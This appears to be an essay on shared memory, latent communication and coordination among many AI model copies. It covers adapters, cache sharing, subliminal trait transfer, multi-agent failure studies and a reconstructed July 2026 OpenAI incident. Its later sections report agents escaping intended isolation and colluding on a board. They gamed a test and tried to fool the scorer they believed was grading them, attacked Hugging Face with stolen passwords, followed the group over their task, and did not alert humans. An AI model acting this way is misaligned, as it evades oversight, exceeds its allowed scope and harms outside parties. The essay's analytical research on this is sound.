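The simplest shared memory is a shared file. One instance saves a note that the hotel has closed, and when another instance needs the note, software finds it and adds it to that instance's context. This can take seconds, which is faster than Bostrom's hour. A shared file also works between different models, and people can correct the notes.

Many copies can write more notes than any one of them can read. Composer 2.5, a model from the code-editor company Cursor, accepts up to 200,000 tokens of input, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. If 1,000 instances each wrote a 200-token note every hour, one hour's notes would fill that space. Bostrom's billion copies would write a million times as much, so each copy could read only one note in a million and would rely on search to find the right ones. Bostrom wanted every copy to know what any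 copy had learned. With notes, a copy can look up what another has learned, but only if something in its task prompts a search. A company's human staff can share notes in the same way, though they read far more slowly.

Cursor also comes closest to Bostrom's timetable for changing the weights themselves. Its Tab model suggests edits that the programmer accepts or ignores. Cursor reports over 400 million requests a day and uses programmers' responses for reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely. Rolling out a new version and collecting the data for the next step takes 1.5 to 2 hours. One version trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

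This kind of memory differs from the one Bostrom described. In two hours, Tab handles about 33 million requests. If each yields one bit, for whether the suggestion was accepted, all users together supply about 4 megabytes of feedback in that time. The feedback adjusts general habits, such as when to stay silent, but doesn't give every instance specific facts, such as which function a certain programmer renamed this morning.

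Cursor has used a similar loop for Composer, which carries out longer programming tasks, producing a new version every five hours. According to Daily Dose of Data Science, in a test on live users, Composer 1.5's edits survived in users' code 2.28% more often with the loop, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Such gains may compound as new versions arrive, as the article suggests, but not at that rate for long, because the share of edits that survive can't exceed 100%.

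Cursor calls its approach to Tab unusual because most other providers release a new model only every few months. Continual learning, in which a model keeps learning from its work without losing older abilities, was still mostly a research problem in 2026. SEAL forgets earlier passages, and repeated edits can do hidden damage. Cursor's loop probably avoids some of these problems because it trains on data from a vast mix of users doing one kind of work, with a quick signal of success.

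There are also practical reasons not to change a model's weights after deployment. A model that learned from every conversation might repeat one customer's secrets to another. Users could deliberately teach it falsehoods, and testers would have only hours to find out what each update had done. Instances that learned separately could also no longer share one set of weights, so a thousand instances of Mistral Large 4 would need a thousand terabytes instead of one.

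### Adapters and merged skills

Developers can greatly reduce that cost by training an adapter, a small correction that they add to fixed weights. The usual kind, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, replaces a weight matrix W₀ with

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

Here B and A are two thin matrices, r is their shared inner dimension, or rank, and α sets the size of the correction. If W₀ is 8,192 × 8,192, it contains about 67 million weights. With r = 8, the adapter needs 8 × (8,192 + 8,192) = 131,072 numbers, or 512 times fewer. At that ratio, a separate adapter for a one-terabyte model would take up about two gigabytes.

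Adapters come closest so far to Sotala's transfer of skills. A company can train one instance's adapter on tax law and send the file to every other instance that runs on the same base weights, W₀. A network of a different shape can't use the file, and a network with the same shape but different weights would add a correction that was trained for W₀.

An instance that needs tax law and medicine at once is harder to provide for. Developers can try model merging, which adds up the changes that separate rounds of training made to a common starting point θ₀:

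θ = θ₀ + Σ λᵢ(θᵢ − θ₀)

θᵢ stands for the weights after training on skill i, and λᵢ sets how much of that change to include. Hinton's averaging is a special case. If each copy takes one training step, then θᵢ − θ₀ = −ηgᵢ, and setting every λᵢ to 1/N gives θ₀ − ηg. In training, however, the copies average after each step and compute their next gradients from the shared result. In merging, each copy may have taken thousands of steps without any information about what the others were changing.

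An example with two weights, u and v, shows how combining separately trained changes can fail. Suppose both weights start at 0, the first skill works when u + v = 2, and the second works when u = 2. Gradient descent on the first skill alone changes both weights equally and ends at (1, 1), while training on the second alone ends at (2, 0). Adding the two changes gives (3, 1). The sum is now 4, so the first skill is as far off as before training, and u is 1 too high for the second. Averaging the changes gives (1.5, 0.5), where the first skill works but u is 0.5 too low for the second. Training on both skills together would have reached (2, 0), where both work.

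A real network has billions of weights, and two skills may depend on largely separate combinations of them. Merging the skills then does little harm, but nobody can tell in advance which combinations each skill depends on. Sotala's proposal required a skill to form a self-contained part of the mind. An adapter is self-contained as a file, but its effects on the network's other skills have to be tested every time.

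### Sending internal states instead of words

Patel's other route skips both words and training. At each step, a model with a vocabulary of 128,000 words or word parts picks one, which conveys at most log₂(128,000), or about 17 bits. Just before that, its last layer holds an internal state, which in a large model might consist of 8,192 numbers of 16 bits each:

8,192 × 16 = 131,072 bits

That is about 7,700 times as much. *The Latent Space* (2026), a survey, cites theoretical analyses in which models that exchange internal states (latent communication) can express strictly more than models that exchange text.

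Most of the extra capacity isn't usable information. Rounding the numbers more coarsely often hardly changes what a network writes. More importantly, the weights and the text the network has read fully determine its state. When a copy reads a report of 1,000 tokens, its states at a single layer take up 131 million bits, but a second copy could reconstruct them all from the tokens, which take up only 17,000 bits. Sending states between copies therefore mostly saves work. It saves the most when the sender would otherwise have to write a long explanation, since models write much more slowly than they read.

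Fu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Cache-to-Cache*, tested this with pairs of different models. In their method, both models read the same question, and a small trained network F combines their key-value caches, the numbers that each model stores for the tokens in its context:

new cache at layer n = Rₙ + Fₙ(Rₙ, Sₙ)

where Rₙ is the receiver's cache and Sₙ the sender's cache at the matching layer. The weights of the two models stay fixed, and a learned switch decides which layers get the addition.

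Combining the two models' caches raised the score of a receiver with 0.6 billion weights by 3.1 to 5.4 percentage points, depending on the sender, compared with having the sender write out its analysis. Answers also came 2.5 times as fast on average. In one pairing, the sender took 1.3 seconds to write 80 tokens, while combining the caches took 0.09 seconds.

Two of their control experiments make the result less impressive as communication. When they replaced the receiver's cache with a translation of the sender's, instead of adding to it, accuracy fell from 48.0% to 20.7%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. They also tested the same model as both sender and receiver. The receiver scored 41.5% with fine-tuning alone, 46.4% with a second copy of itself as sender, and 48.0% with a different model as sender. So about three quarters of the gain over fine-tuning did not require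 a different model. Two copies that have read the same question have no new information to exchange, so that part of the gain must come from the additional processing.

Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, used true copies. In one arrangement, four instances of a model act as planner, critic, refiner and solver, and only the solver produces text. Each of the other three feeds its last-layer state back in as its next input, after a matrix multiplication that makes the state resemble the input for an ordinary token, and repeats this for up to 80 steps. It then passes its whole cache to the next instance. The method needs no extra training.

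They calculated that such steps could be up to 471 times as efficient as text for a model with 14 billion weights, if the states store concepts in the way their proof assumes. The measured gains were much smaller. Accuracy was on average 2.8% higher than with text in the chain, and 4.6% higher when several specialists reported to a summarizer. On one mathematics contest, accuracy rose from 53.3% to 56.7%, which is one more problem out of 30, and on a set of school problems the smallest model did slightly worse than with text. The speed-up of about four times in both arrangements is more convincing.

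Later experiments show how much data sharing caches requires. In *When Latent Agents Lie* (2026), copies of a small model solved 22 of 65 problems when they shared full caches and 15 when they shared text, but each problem required an average of 279 megabytes of cache. Sending that much takes a fiftieth of a second on a fast link inside a data centre and 22 seconds on a home connection of 100 megabits a second. Researchers are trying to reduce the amount sent. *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) describes a method that sends only the most important layers, and *A Token/KV-Cache Communication Media Selection and Resource Allocation Strategy for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) describes another method that compresses the cache.

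None of this comes close to ending miscommunication. Copies do associate the same concepts with the same words, as Sotala expected, which removes one source of misunderstanding. But their contexts differ. If an instance reports that it has "fixed the file", a copy that has been working on a different file may think the message refers to its own. Sending the entire cache would make clear which file was meant, but no instance has room for the caches of a thousand others. Somebody has to choose what to pass on, and a bad choice, like a bad summary, leaves out what mattered.

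### A preference hidden in numbers

Bostrom made memory sharing conditional on a standard format, and a 2025 experiment by Alex Cloud and colleagues provides a partial test of that condition. They instructed a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then removed anything that referred to the trait and fine-tuned a second copy of the model on the numbers. The second copy tended to name the owl as its favourite animal. This effect, which they called subliminal learning, mostly disappeared when the two models came from different base models.

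Part of the explanation is mathematical. Suppose that the student has weights θ₀ and the teacher θ₀ + δ, where δ is the small change that gave the teacher its trait. On the number sequences, their outputs differ by about Jδ, where J records how each output responds to each weight. A training step that reduces the squared difference between the outputs moves the student's weights by

Δ = ηJᵀJδ

and the overlap between this movement and the teacher's change is

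δ · Δ = η|Jδ|²

which is never negative. Whatever the material, imitation doesn't push the student away from the teacher's change, and usually pulls it closer. The argument needs both models to start from the same θ₀.

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that the instruction to love an animal shifts the teacher's internal states in a roughly constant direction, and that the student learns a shift in nearly the same direction. Undoing the student's shift removed over half of the acquired behaviour. Different models represent concepts by different directions, which would explain why the trait rarely passes between them.

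Others have disputed how robust subliminal learning is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, got the effect only with adapters of a suitable rank and not with full fine-tuning. The effect also depended on the prompt. One student model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training, it mentioned them in 50.4% of its answers when given the standard instructions it had trained with, and in 12.9% without them. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, got the effect with full fine-tuning in a very small model, so it isn't only a product of adapters.

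Shared weights greatly help transfer between teacher and student but are not strictly necessary. Tang and colleagues counted a transfer when a student gave the animal a higher probability than any student in the control group did. Among the small Pythia models, this happened in 97% of runs when teacher and student came from the same trained model, with a typical rise of 35 percentage points. When the models differed in their starting weights and the order of their training data, it happened in 19% of runs, with a typical rise of 0.8 points in those runs.

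The advantage of shared weights largely disappeared when students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token instead of from the numbers it generated. Teacher and student still needed compatible vocabularies, so the vocabulary seems to have acted as the standard format. This supports a looser version of Bostrom's condition, in which the models need some common code but it can be a public list of tokens.

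Subliminal learning is an impractical way to share memories. Nief and colleagues used 10,000 examples to pass on a liking that one sentence in the prompt would have produced. Subliminal learning matters more as a side effect, because copies that learn from one another's output may acquire tendencies that nobody intended to share and that nobody can find by reading the data.

### Reasons to keep text

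Patel raises an argument against his own forecast in a footnote. Converting thoughts into separate tokens forces the sender to compress them, and compression may be what turns detail into insight. He compares this to leaders who make their staff keep things simple. He adds that the tokens need not belong to any human language, so the argument supports compressing messages but not making them readable by humans.

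Tokens may also stop small errors from building up. A slightly distorted internal state usually still leads to the same word, so the next step starts from the exact word, whereas an internal state fed straight back in keeps its distortion. In Zou and colleagues' experiments, accuracy peaked at around 40 to 80 silent steps and then levelled off or fell. They suspect that the extra steps added redundant thoughts, but accumulated error would produce much the same pattern.

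Text also works between any two models, whereas Fu and colleagues had to train a new connecting network for each pair, and they regard larger groups as an open problem. A company that replaces its model can keep its notes but would have to throw away its stored caches and probably its adapters.

People can also read text, so an employer can search the messages between a thousand instances for the moment when a project went wrong, and delete a false note before it spreads. Zou and colleagues built a "debug mode" that turns the silent steps into words, but its users have to trust the translation, and models can give false accounts of their own internal states. The owl experiments show that ordinary text isn't fully transparent either, because a person could check every number and still miss the preference. Researchers may do better by looking at the weights. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*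 (2026) describes a way to identify a hidden trait from the student's adapter without seeing its training data.

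## Coordination among many copies, 2025 and 2026

Instances that can pass each other notes or internal states may still work badly together. Sotala listed "perfect co-operation" as one advantage, but it requires solving three separate problems: conflicting interests, unequal information and the division of labour.

Suppose a hotel group uses copies of one model to buy its supplies. If each copy buys for a different hotel and the warehouse has only 500 sheets left, the copies have conflicting goals. If they all buy for the same hotel, they share a goal, but one copy may have received notice that a supplier is bankrupt while another is about to send that supplier a deposit. Even copies with the same goal and the same information can all order sheets and leave the hotel without towels.

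Sotala's remedy for Olson's free riders, which was to leave out selfishness, would stop the copies from fighting over the sheets. It would not get the news of the bankruptcy to the copy that needs it, or decide who orders the towels. Identical copies may even find it harder than people do to divide up work. A plumber and an electrician can see at once who should do what, while copies have no such differences to go by. If n copies each pick one of n jobs at random, the share of jobs that nobody picks is on average

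(1 − 1/n)ⁿ

which is 35% for ten copies and about 37% for a hundred. If the copies all reason in the same way instead of picking at random, they may all choose the same job.

### One set of weights, many goals

Fine-tuning gives all instances of a model some common tendencies, such as politeness or a reluctance to help with certain crimes. But an instance's goals at a given moment come mostly from its context. If a buyer and a seller both use the same model to haggle over a car, one instance tries to lower the price and the other tries to raise it.

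Instances can have different goals even when their instructions match word for word. "Keep the hotel open" describes the same outcome for every copy that reads it. "Finish my task" describes a different outcome for each copy, because "my" refers to whoever is reading. Suppose that an instance can run an experiment that lowers its own chance of success by 10 percentage points and raises the chances of 100 other instances by 1 point each. The expected number of finished tasks changes by

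100 × 0.01 − 0.10 = +0.90

An instance will run the experiment if its goal is to get as many tasks finished as possible, but not if its goal is to finish its own task. Copying the weights therefore doesn't produce what Bostrom calls a copy clan, because the members of a clan must share a goal.

### The economic case for identical values

In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, the computer engineer Wei Dai (2019) argued that copies with the same values could run far larger organizations than people can. Big companies have advantages, such as spreading fixed costs over more sales, but the cost of coordinating people grows faster than their number, so companies tend to stop growing at a certain size. Dai blamed much of this cost on differences in values. For example, employers have to monitor employees, and people with private information often have reasons not to reveal it.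 If all the workers were copies of an AGI that served the chief executive's intentions, they could rely on each other to answer questions truthfully. Dai saw no reason, on efficiency grounds alone, why copies of a single AGI should not run a whole economy. He feared that some countries would try this, and that others would have to follow or fall behind.

A simple model shows how much depends on the costs that remain. Let each worker add output worth a, and let every pair of workers cost c in friction. A firm with n workers gains from hiring another as long as

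a > cn

With a = 100 and c = 0.1, the firm stops growing at 1,000 workers. If identical values removed 90% of the friction, it would stop at 10,000. The firm would have no size limit only if they removed all of the friction.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, doubted in a reply that conflicting values were the main problem. In his experience of large companies, he had not been at odds with the company, but its plan was too big and complex for him to understand. Even if every worker wanted the company to succeed, explaining the whole plan to each of them might not be worth the effort. Dai answered with an idea from Hanson, that such a company could run each division almost as a separate company, with a chief executive who steps in only when coordination would clearly be worthwhile. Shah came to agree that conflicts of interest were probably the bigger problem. Dai remained somewhat unsure,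 because Hanson had also written that "even perfect value matching is consistent with quite poor coordination" and had not replied when Dai asked what else was needed.

Another commenter pointed out that Bostrom had made much the same argument in *Superintelligence*: an AI whose parts are perfectly loyal has no disgruntled employees for a competitor to bribe. Patel's later claim that fully automated firms would escape the conflict between owners and managers also assumes this loyalty.

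Dai thought that AGI copies would have an advantage here over emulations. A company that hires the best emulation for every job ends up with people who have different values. If it copies one person instead, the values match, but most of the copies do jobs that someone else would do better. Dai expected that copies of an AGI could specialise and probably keep their shared values. The insecure-code experiment gives reason to doubt that specialising always preserves values, because narrow training in programming changed a model's answers about people and AI.

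The argument is sound for copies that have the same values, but it assumes that they do. Shah noted that it would not apply to a collection of AI services each optimized for its own task, and Dai agreed. Today's instances fall somewhere between these two cases, because they have the same weights but separate instructions. People have strong incentives to connect them anyway. *AGIs as collectives*, another forum post, points out that anyone with one capable AGI would want many copies of it, and that copies that produce new knowledge are more useful if they can share it.

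### What goes wrong in teams

Most experiments on teams of agents give them one common job, so the experiments test how well agents handle information and divide labour when their interests hardly conflict. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 200 records of such teams at work. The teams ran on seven frameworks, which are programs that give instances roles such as planner, programmer and tester. With GPT-4o and Claude 3 models, the teams failed at 41% to 86.7% of their tasks, depending on the framework and the kind of task.

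Cemri and colleagues sorted the failures into 14 types in three groups. Faults in the system's design, such as agents not following the task description or repeating finished steps, made up 41.8%. Another 36.9% arose between agents, for example when one ignored what another had told it or guessed instead of asking for clarification. The remaining 21.3% were failures to check the result properly. None of the three groups consists of agents pursuing rival interests, partly because the frameworks gave them none. Even so, the finding supports Shah's point that agents can share a goal and still fail.

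Cemri and colleagues argued that a better model would not be enough, because a badly structured organization fails even when its people are very capable. The models they used are now old, and newer ones certainly make fewer of these mistakes. But teams whose members work for different owners have further problems. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) lists several that have no counterpart among the 14 types of failure, including cases where one agent has a useful ability and the others never discover it. Some of the old failures disappear in such teams. For example, agents that each keep their own context can't lose a shared conversation history.

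Small losses add up when work passes through many hands. Suppose that a job requires 50 hand-offs from one instance to the next, and that each hand-off preserves everything important 98% of the time. The whole chain then works with probability

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

If a check after every hand-off catches half of the errors and someone corrects them, the figure rises to 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. If the check catches nine in ten, the figure rises to 0.998⁵⁰, or about 90%. A copy doing the checking, though, would tend to miss the errors it would make itself.

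*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) points out that an unchecked error can pass down the whole chain. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents that forecast the outcome of a prediction market in stages. The later stages gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. In another case, agents criticised each other's forecasts, and the agent with the correct minority view abandoned it. These are individual cases, but the second suggests that agreement among copies is not a reliable sign of good coordination.

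### Which jobs gain from a team

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, measured when a team of agents does better than one. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, with the same tools and prompts and a matched computing budget, so a single agent got more rounds of work than each member of a team. They compared the single agent with four kinds of team. In independent teams, the agents worked separately, and software joined their outputs without comparing them. In centralized teams, an orchestrator handed out work and checked it. In decentralized teams, all the agents debated with one another. Hybrid teams combined an orchestrator with some direct discussion between agents.

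The results depended heavily on the task. The table gives average scores for the single agent and the best and worst teams on four of the six sets. The independent team's scores on finance and web research are calculated from the percentage changes that Kim and colleagues report.

| Task | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% (centralized) | about 55% (independent) |
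| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% (decentralized) | about 21% (independent) |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% (decentralized) | about 56% (independent) |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% (hybrid) | 17.0% (independent) |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents, because one can read regulatory filings while another searches the news. Planning in the game Minecraft is harder to divide. A single agent made a stone wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving six blocks into place and crafting the wall. A centralized team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see. Only the third agent did any necessary work, and the team used much of its budget on messages, though the task needed almost none.

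Kim and colleagues measured the overhead of teams, in extra tokens or turns relative to a single agent, at 58% for independent teams, 285% for centralized teams and 515% for hybrid teams. They also reported that independent teams amplified errors 17.2-fold and centralized teams only 4.4-fold. These two error figures estimate extra work from the records of each run, not the ratio of wrong answers. The number of failed tasks typically rose by a factor of only 1.1 to 1.3.

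They concluded that adding agents tends to hurt once a single agent succeeds more than 45% of the time. This is at best a tendency, since a single agent succeeded at 62.9% of the office tasks and a decentralized team still did slightly better. With only six sets of tasks, the effect of a high starting score is also hard to separate from that of a task that can't be split up. Their statistical model explained only about 37% of the variation in performance, though it picked the best arrangement in 87% of new cases.

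Matching the budgets makes the comparison fair, but companies don't always do so when they use teams. *How we built our multi-agent research system* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a lead agent running on Claude Opus 4 that sends several instances of the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 to search in parallel. On the company's own research test, the team scored 90.2% higher than a single instance of Opus 4. It also used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and Anthropic found that token use alone explained 80% of the variation in scores on a public test of web research. Much of the gain may therefore have come from the extra tokens rather than from coordination. A team can still be worth the added expense, because it spreads the work over several contexts and finishes sooner than one instance would.

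Anthropic's engineers also had to teach the lead agent to delegate. Early versions sent out 50 agents for simple questions. When the instructions were too brief, one agent researched the 2021 car chip shortage while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains.

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, January 2026) tested pairs of agents without a leader. Each agent had to add a different feature to the same program, and the features could clash if the agents didn't agree on how to build them. Across more than 600 tasks, pairs succeeded about 30% less often than one agent that built both features. The agents' messages to each other were often vague, late or wrong. They also broke promises about which parts of the code they would change and misjudged what their partners would do. Even with the same weights, an agent couldn't reliably tell what its partner was doing, because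 the partner was looking at different files and had already made different choices.

The 64 instances that translated Bun did much better, but people had solved most of the coordination problem before the instances started.

### The message board of July 2026

The strongest evidence that instances can act together without anyone planning it comes from an accident at OpenAI. In July 2026 the company ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent has to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed what they did from about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files in *Brief independent investigation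 of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 95% of the agents involved were instances of one unreleased research model, and the rest of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Many of the agents had unsolvable tasks. ExploitGym's makers estimate that 30 to 40% of its target programs can't be broken into through the specified weakness. One agent with such a task posted a request for ideas where others could see it, and within three hours 53 agents had posted over a thousand messages. They soon worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task without solving it. But they had read the paper describing the test, and believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for getting answers this way. They spent the following days looking for a general way to fool the scorer.

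OpenAI had never set up such a check. The agents could have earned full marks by submitting the answers they had already worked out. Instead, more than a thousand instances exchanged tens of thousands of messages and kept working on an obstacle that didn't exist. People might have made the same mistake after reading the same paper, but it is what we would expect from correlated errors, and the agents did not correct it by talking to each other.

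The agents divided up work better than the pairs in *CooperBench*. An agent with a large remaining budget took over the notes of the agent that had started the board and became the main coordinator. It sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active, and the recipients passed parts of their work on to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that could be traced back to the coordinator. The agents also developed rules for shared files, under which one agent was the "owner" and others could post HOLD or VETO. When one file went missing and its owner didn't respond, another agent looked up what the group had done in a similar case, announced a countdown, received no veto and restored the file. The owner later came back, thanked the agent and left the file as it was.

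Other attempts went badly. One agent proposed a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. Agents overwrote each other's work despite a HOLD. One accidentally posted under another's name and set off an action that nobody wanted. Agents then began to sign important messages cryptographically, but at least one accepted a signature without checking it. Several announced patterns in the system's restarts that later restarts disproved. Wijk and colleagues found that the group achieved some things that a single long-running agent probably couldn't have, but they found it hard to tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. By 13 July, the end of the period they studied, the agents had not found the general method they were looking for.

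### What the agents wanted and what the others did

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of the search for information about the scorer. An AI system classified the stated reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and each agent could have several reasons.

| Stated reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
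| Shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| Seeing what they could find | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Restarting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents or the group | 21 |

Wijk and colleagues had no time to check these classifications carefully. They relied on instances of GPT-5.6 Sol for much of their analysis, and warned that the instances often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reading about and may have exaggerated how coordinated the agents were.

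Some agents risked ruining their own runs to help the group learn how the scoring worked. The coordinator appointed recruiters to find volunteers for these experiments, and they mostly approached agents that had little budget left or that expected to be disqualified because they had already seen the answer improperly. One such agent had a large budget and hesitated, but gave in after others urged it to go ahead. It reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." An agent that expects to fail anyway loses little by helping, so this is weaker evidence of altruism than it sounds. The agent that had first proposed one of these experiments removed its own version minutes before submitting, because it thought the risk to its task outweighed what the others would learn.

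But the agents also gave away discoveries that couldn't help their own tasks, and Wijk and colleagues noticed none of the free riding that Olson predicted from selfish members of a large group.

Most agents that had the chance to join the attack did. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when it began, over 90% took part and at most about 50 abstained. Most of the roughly 500 board users who didn't attack Hugging Face must therefore have spent less time there or no longer been active. Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some asked themselves whether it was ethical. One refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. Another kept using a stolen password but decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. When an agent asked the board for permission to email a stranger for access to some data, another vetoed the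 idea as social engineering, and the first agent obeyed.

A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a human and none that tried. Some decided it wasn't their job, and others saw no way to do it and didn't look for one. Tens of thousands of agents in the test never used the board. The transcripts came from agents that did, so nobody can tell from them how many of the others could have found the board and left it alone.

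### Shared goals, a shared task or imitation

At least three explanations fit these events. The agents may have had a common goal, such as the success of the whole group. Each agent's only goal may have been to pass its own test, and it may have helped the others because they all faced the same scorer. Or the agents may have followed requests in the messages they received, or copied what other agents were doing.

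The stated reasons fit a shared task best, since 97 of 100 agents said they wanted to know about the scorer and only 21 mentioned helping others. It also fits that the main coordinator seems to have lost interest in Hugging Face when its agents found no link to the test. But the board's founder handed over its notes as its own run was ending, which a purely selfish agent would have had no reason to do. The founder's successor had the same task, so perhaps the founder wanted that task solved and didn't mind which instance solved it. Copies could share such a goal only if they had the same task.

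There is also good evidence for imitation. One agent admitted that the attack was out of scope and went on, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another concluded, "We should obey collective." A researcher told Wijk and colleagues that the agents had collaborated with other agents in some of their training, so they may have treated requests on the board much like instructions. The share of agents taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90% after one of them announced a breakthrough. That could be imitation, but the announcement also gave every agent a better reason to expect results. Imitation can't explain why agents began answering each other's questions on the first evening, when there was hardly anything to imitate.

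Experiments could distinguish between the explanations by changing one condition at a time. For each explanation, the table gives the result to expect if it alone were correct.

| Change to the test | Common goal | Shared task | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give one agent a task it can solve alone | It still helps the others | It finishes its own task | It does what the others are doing |
| Allow only one agent in ten to pass | Cooperation continues | Agents hide what they know | Cooperation continues while the messages stay friendly |
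| Leave the facts on the board but remove requests and signs of teamwork | Agents start to organize | Agents use the facts and trade where it helps them | Most agents work alone |
| Fill the board with agents that refuse to cheat | Agents try to persuade them | Agents cheat alone | Most agents refuse |

The second change would be the most informative, because it is the only one that sets the agents' interests against each other. In the actual test, one agent's success took nothing from the others, so they gave up little by cooperating, whatever they wanted. Researchers could also repeat the test with versions of a model from before and after it was trained to collaborate. METR had already called for investigations into whether instances colluded and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent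 root cause investigations*. Wijk and colleagues could not run such experiments on the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated and locked away after the incident.

On present evidence, the agents most likely worked on the same problem because they faced a common obstacle, and worked on it together because they had learned to help and to follow requests. The transcripts can be explained without a lasting common aim that the instances would bring to their next task. This cooperation is much more limited than that of the self-sacrificing "superorganism" Sotala described.

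At OpenAI, hundreds of instances attacked an outside company although each had its own task and nobody had given them a common goal, which the old lists treated as the condition for united action. The instances could communicate, many of them had the same problem, and they were inclined to cooperate. Developers can influence all three conditions by keeping instances apart, not setting impossible tasks, and changing what training rewards. In July 2026, OpenAI had intended to keep its instances apart, and ExploitGym's makers had not known which of their tasks were impossible.
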